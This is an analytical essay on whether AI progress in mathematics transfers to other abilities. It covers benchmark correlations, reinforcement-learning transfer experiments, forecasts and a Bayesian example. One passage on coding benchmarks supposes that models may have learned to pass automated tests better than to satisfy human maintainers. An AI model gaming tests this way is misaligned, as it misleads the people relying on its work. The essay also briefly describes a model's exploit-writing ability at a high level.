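One position is that success in mathematics is strong evidence that a system will succeed elsewhere. To write a long proof, a system has to plan, recall what is relevant, notice its own mistakes and keep many steps consistent, and lawyers and engineers have to do the same. There is also a precedent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. Olympiad systems similarly moved from specialised provers to general models between 2024 and 2025. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview about AI and mathematics, opens with the claim that the field is already showing what progress elsewhere will look like.

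The argument against expecting similar success elsewhere is based on how the systems learned. AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal statements, and a checker marked every attempt. Go also had exact rules and unlimited practice games, and AlphaGo, which mastered it, couldn't do anything else. By contrast, a hospital manager's decisions take months to show results, depend partly on luck, and can't be replayed a thousand times with small changes.

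Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving that ability improves the model everywhere. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in the contingent world each improvement needs its own data and training, so a breakthrough in mathematics does little to improve other abilities.

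Even some of the most alarmed readers of the Riemann proof do not predict success everywhere. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including work on making AI better. That covers a great deal, but not the strategy or the fractions lesson.

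### How strongly benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as we would expect if all the tests drew on one ability. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

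A single number per model also predicts scores quite well. The ability scale fitted by Ho and colleagues explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Epoch AI analyzed similar data and found that one weighted sum of the benchmarks captured about half of the total variation. The weights on science questions, mathematics, programming and games were all positive and fairly similar.

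Unfortunately, time alone can produce much of this pattern. Suppose that mathematics and coding are completely separate abilities, but that developers improve both every year. Let a model's score on each be its release date plus independent noise. If V is the variance that comes from release dates, measured in units of the noise variance, the correlation between the two scores is

V/(V + 1)

With V = 2.1 this gives a correlation of 0.68, the same as Epoch AI's figure across categories, even with no shared ability. If we compare only models from a period half as long, V falls to a quarter of its value and the correlation to about 0.35. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

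The choice of benchmarks is a second limitation. The twelve with the largest weights in the sum all have results that a program can score. A high correlation among them is some evidence that ability on one such task carries over to others, but it can't show whether ability carries over to tasks that a program can't score.

After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found a weaker second pattern, in which models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw the list said it simply described Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also produced exceptional ability in mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

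### What happens when a model trains only on mathematics

Training experiments test transfer more directly, because researchers can change one thing and measure its effect on other abilities. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested over 20 open reasoning models and found that most that had become good at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. They suspected that the training method was the reason, so they trained a model with 14 billion parameters in two ways on the same mathematics problems. One was *supervised training*, in which the model learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. The other was *reinforcement learning*, in which it received a reward for each correct final answer.

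| Test | Before | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics, but supervised training damaged many of its other abilities. Huan and colleagues found that supervised training shifted the model's word choices and internal representations further from the original than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how often the model used connecting words such as "but" and "so".

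The summary measure makes the transfer look stronger than it was. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives 80% for other reasoning tasks and 29% for tasks that need little reasoning. A low starting score inflates relative gains. The 80% falls to about 15% without the planning test, where the model started at 10.7, and the 29% falls to about 5% without CoQA. CoQA supplies the passage its questions are about, so a model that answers only a tenth of them correctly is probably getting the format wrong. Part of the apparent transfer may therefore just be learning to give an answer that the grader recognises.

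*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, though only within mathematics. The researchers trained models to find counterexamples to false theorems, then tested them on school word problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 83% to 88%, while imitation gave 82%. The untrained model already formatted its answers correctly, so some of the transfer is real, though small.

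The most useful experiment for this question, in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), includes a task with no right answer. The researchers trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One version trained on competition mathematics, with its answers checked automatically. Another trained on open-ended conversation, with its replies scored by a *reward model*, a separate network trained to predict which replies people prefer.

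| | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics did help with conversation, but it produced less than half of the gain that training on conversation did. More practice of the checkable kind didn't close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored 30.3. (Another language model judged the conversations, so these scores measure what that judge likes.)

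Oddly, the top row shows that training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. This looks like strong evidence for a general ability, but it could also mean that the model already knew the mathematics and almost any reinforcement learning would have drawn it out. Yin and colleagues did check that the model was making fewer reasoning errors, not just fewer format errors.

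Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, give a reason to prefer the second explanation. They trained the same base model on one of four subjects and tested it on all of them. The table shows the gain in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
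| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training in each of the other domains improved the model's mathematics, but training in mathematics did little for the other domains. The logic problems, about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, are very close to mathematics, and a program can check the answers. If mathematical training taught reasoning in general, it should have improved the model's performance on these problems. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining and few such puzzles, so there was more mathematical ability to draw out. The starting scores are consistent with this. Their model began at about 40% on the MATH problems, while Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same model on the same test, also before further training. The two teams generated answers differently, but the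 model could evidently score well above 40% without that training.

Training in mathematics could even harm performance in another subject. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%. When they reversed the order, the science score rose slightly, to 41%.

These models and training runs are small, and frontier developers train on many subjects at once. In models of this size, reinforcement learning in one field improves performance in other fields, but much less than training in those fields does. It transfers most readily to subjects the model already knew from pretraining.

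### How uneven the best models are

Comparing models released at about the same time avoids the problem with dates. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on its capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. OpenAI had also described Astra as the state of the art in software engineering, but it scored 164 there, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The leader in mathematics therefore did not lead in software engineering, but it trailed by only two or three months of progress at the reasoning models' pace of about 14 points a year.

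Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that these indices compare models with each other and measure difficulty by how hard tasks are for AI. A model with the same score in both fields may therefore not be equally good at both by human standards. It could surpass every mathematician but fall short of a good engineer.

Some benchmarks come closer to ordinary work. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades a change to a program by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%. According to Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an earlier Anthropic model had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, which grades changes by running a set of tests. The benchmarks contain different problems, so we can't attribute the whole gap to stricter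 grading, but we would expect a gap in this direction if models had learned to pass tests better than to satisfy maintainers.

Research without a checker seems to be harder still. R&D World describes AI agents that had six days and $3,000 each to do a research project. They reviewed the literature competently, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and their papers got scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

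Having a checker doesn't guarantee success either. Also in November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A simulator makes it easy to practice and to measure success, but the models may have had little practice at controlling robots.

Games give evidence for both sides. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to work out the goal and the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it invented its own shorthand to keep track of the rules. These results are hard to explain as practice on one kind of problem, and they count against Marcus's suspicion that OpenAI's mathematical system might not generalize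 at all. But in July Epoch AI introduced a benchmark that tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it, and found that they struggled to. Progress on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual programming tasks, did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived, which also fits the contingent view.

### Daniel Litt's cautions

Litt, the mathematician who predicted that AI would soon settle mildly interesting conjectures, has also given careful reasons for not reading too much into mathematical results. After the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025, Litt wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Litt listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and lack of training data as likely obstacles, but acknowledged that some of them might soon be overcome.

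In January 2026 Litt told Epoch AI that there was about a 15% chance of anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis within ten years. Litt expected at most one Millennium problem to be solved in that time, and none by an AI working autonomously.

Later events went against most of these predictions. If Litt's 15% is spread evenly over the ten years, it implies a chance of about 1.3% of a proof by 20 November 2026, a surprise of more than six bits. Two Millennium problems were solved within ten months. The prediction about autonomy may still be technically correct, since OpenAI's staff steered the work on Navier–Stokes and a mathematician worked with Claude on Riemann, but few people would have taken it to allow for these results. Litt had begun to revise these views well before then. In a March 2025 bet, Litt gave 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be producing papers as good as the year's best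 at a cost similar to a human's. By February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

In January, Litt expected mathematics to follow the same pattern as other work. He thought that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months, and that good mathematical research would probably follow once they could do software projects of that length. The prediction failed because the famous proofs came while METR's estimate for software tasks was about a work week. Mathematics turned out to be easier for AI than the time it takes people would suggest. The Riemann proof therefore doesn't show that models can now do any job that takes months, since that inference assumes tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for AI.

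Another of Litt's cautions, that the same question tests different things in people and models, still holds. People know little, so to solve a hard problem they usually have to discover the intermediate facts by reasoning, whereas a model that has read the whole literature can often recall them. A score that would identify a successful researcher therefore needn't predict research ability in a model. Epoch AI's interviewer added that models did worse on FrontierMath problems that needed more background or longer calculation, but no worse on those that their authors had rated as needing more creativity.

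Litt's last two obstacles, unclear rewards and lack of training data, also remain for most work outside mathematics.

### Mythos and computer security

The best-known case of an ability spreading comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected organisations.

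Outside evaluators also found a large improvement. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, whereas Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access.

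*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and that its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic says more narrowly that it did not *explicitly* train the model to have these skills, which leaves room for a good deal of indirect practice. A model that learns to repair programs will encounter many security flaws, because many ordinary bugs are security flaws. Anthropic's system card also reports a "striking leap" over its previous best model on many benchmarks, so security was one of many things that improved together.

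If Anthropic's account is right, this is good evidence that an ability can reach a dangerous level without anyone aiming for it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. That resembles the theories in which a task becomes possible once the last of several component skills is good enough.

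But security work is similar to other coding. It uses the same programs and languages, and an exploit either works or doesn't. Mythos shows transfer from one checkable field to a neighbouring one, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, but it provides little evidence about the hospital manager's work.

### Two readers of the same proof

Suppose that two people, Ana and Ben, want to know whether by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to choose a research question and write a paper that a good journal accepts, without help. Both start at 28%. They also agree about mathematics. Each gives a 30% chance to the view that AI reasoning on checkable problems is improving very fast. On that view a proof like Riemann's had a 60% chance of appearing by now, and otherwise 10%. When the proof appears, both raise the 30% to

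0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

Ana and Ben disagree only about transfer. Ana thinks fast progress on checkable problems would make the research paper very likely, while Ben thinks it would make little difference.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the paper if checkable reasoning is improving very fast | 70% | 35% |
| Chance of the paper if it isn't | 10% | 25% |
| Estimate before the proof | 28% | 28% |
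| Estimate after the proof | 53% | 32% |
| Estimate after a second, equally surprising proof | 66% | 34% |

Each revision equals the gap between the first two rows multiplied by the change in belief about mathematics. That change is 42 percentage points for both Ana and Ben, so Ana's gap of 60 points gives a revision of about 25 points and Ben's gap of 10 points gives one of about 4, without either of them having made a mistake.

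The second proof changes both estimates less than the first did, because both people were already fairly sure that mathematics was advancing fast. In practice it should change them even less, since two proofs from similar systems are not independent evidence. No number of further proofs can raise Ben's estimate above 35%.

The proofs can't show who is right about transfer either, because Ana expected them as much as Ben did. For a related task such as finding security flaws, the Mythos case supports a gap closer to Ana's. For choosing a research question, the small training experiments and the rejected papers fit Ben's better, though the papers came from systems that newer ones may have surpassed. A paper accepted after one of those six-day runs would change Ben's view much more than another theorem would.
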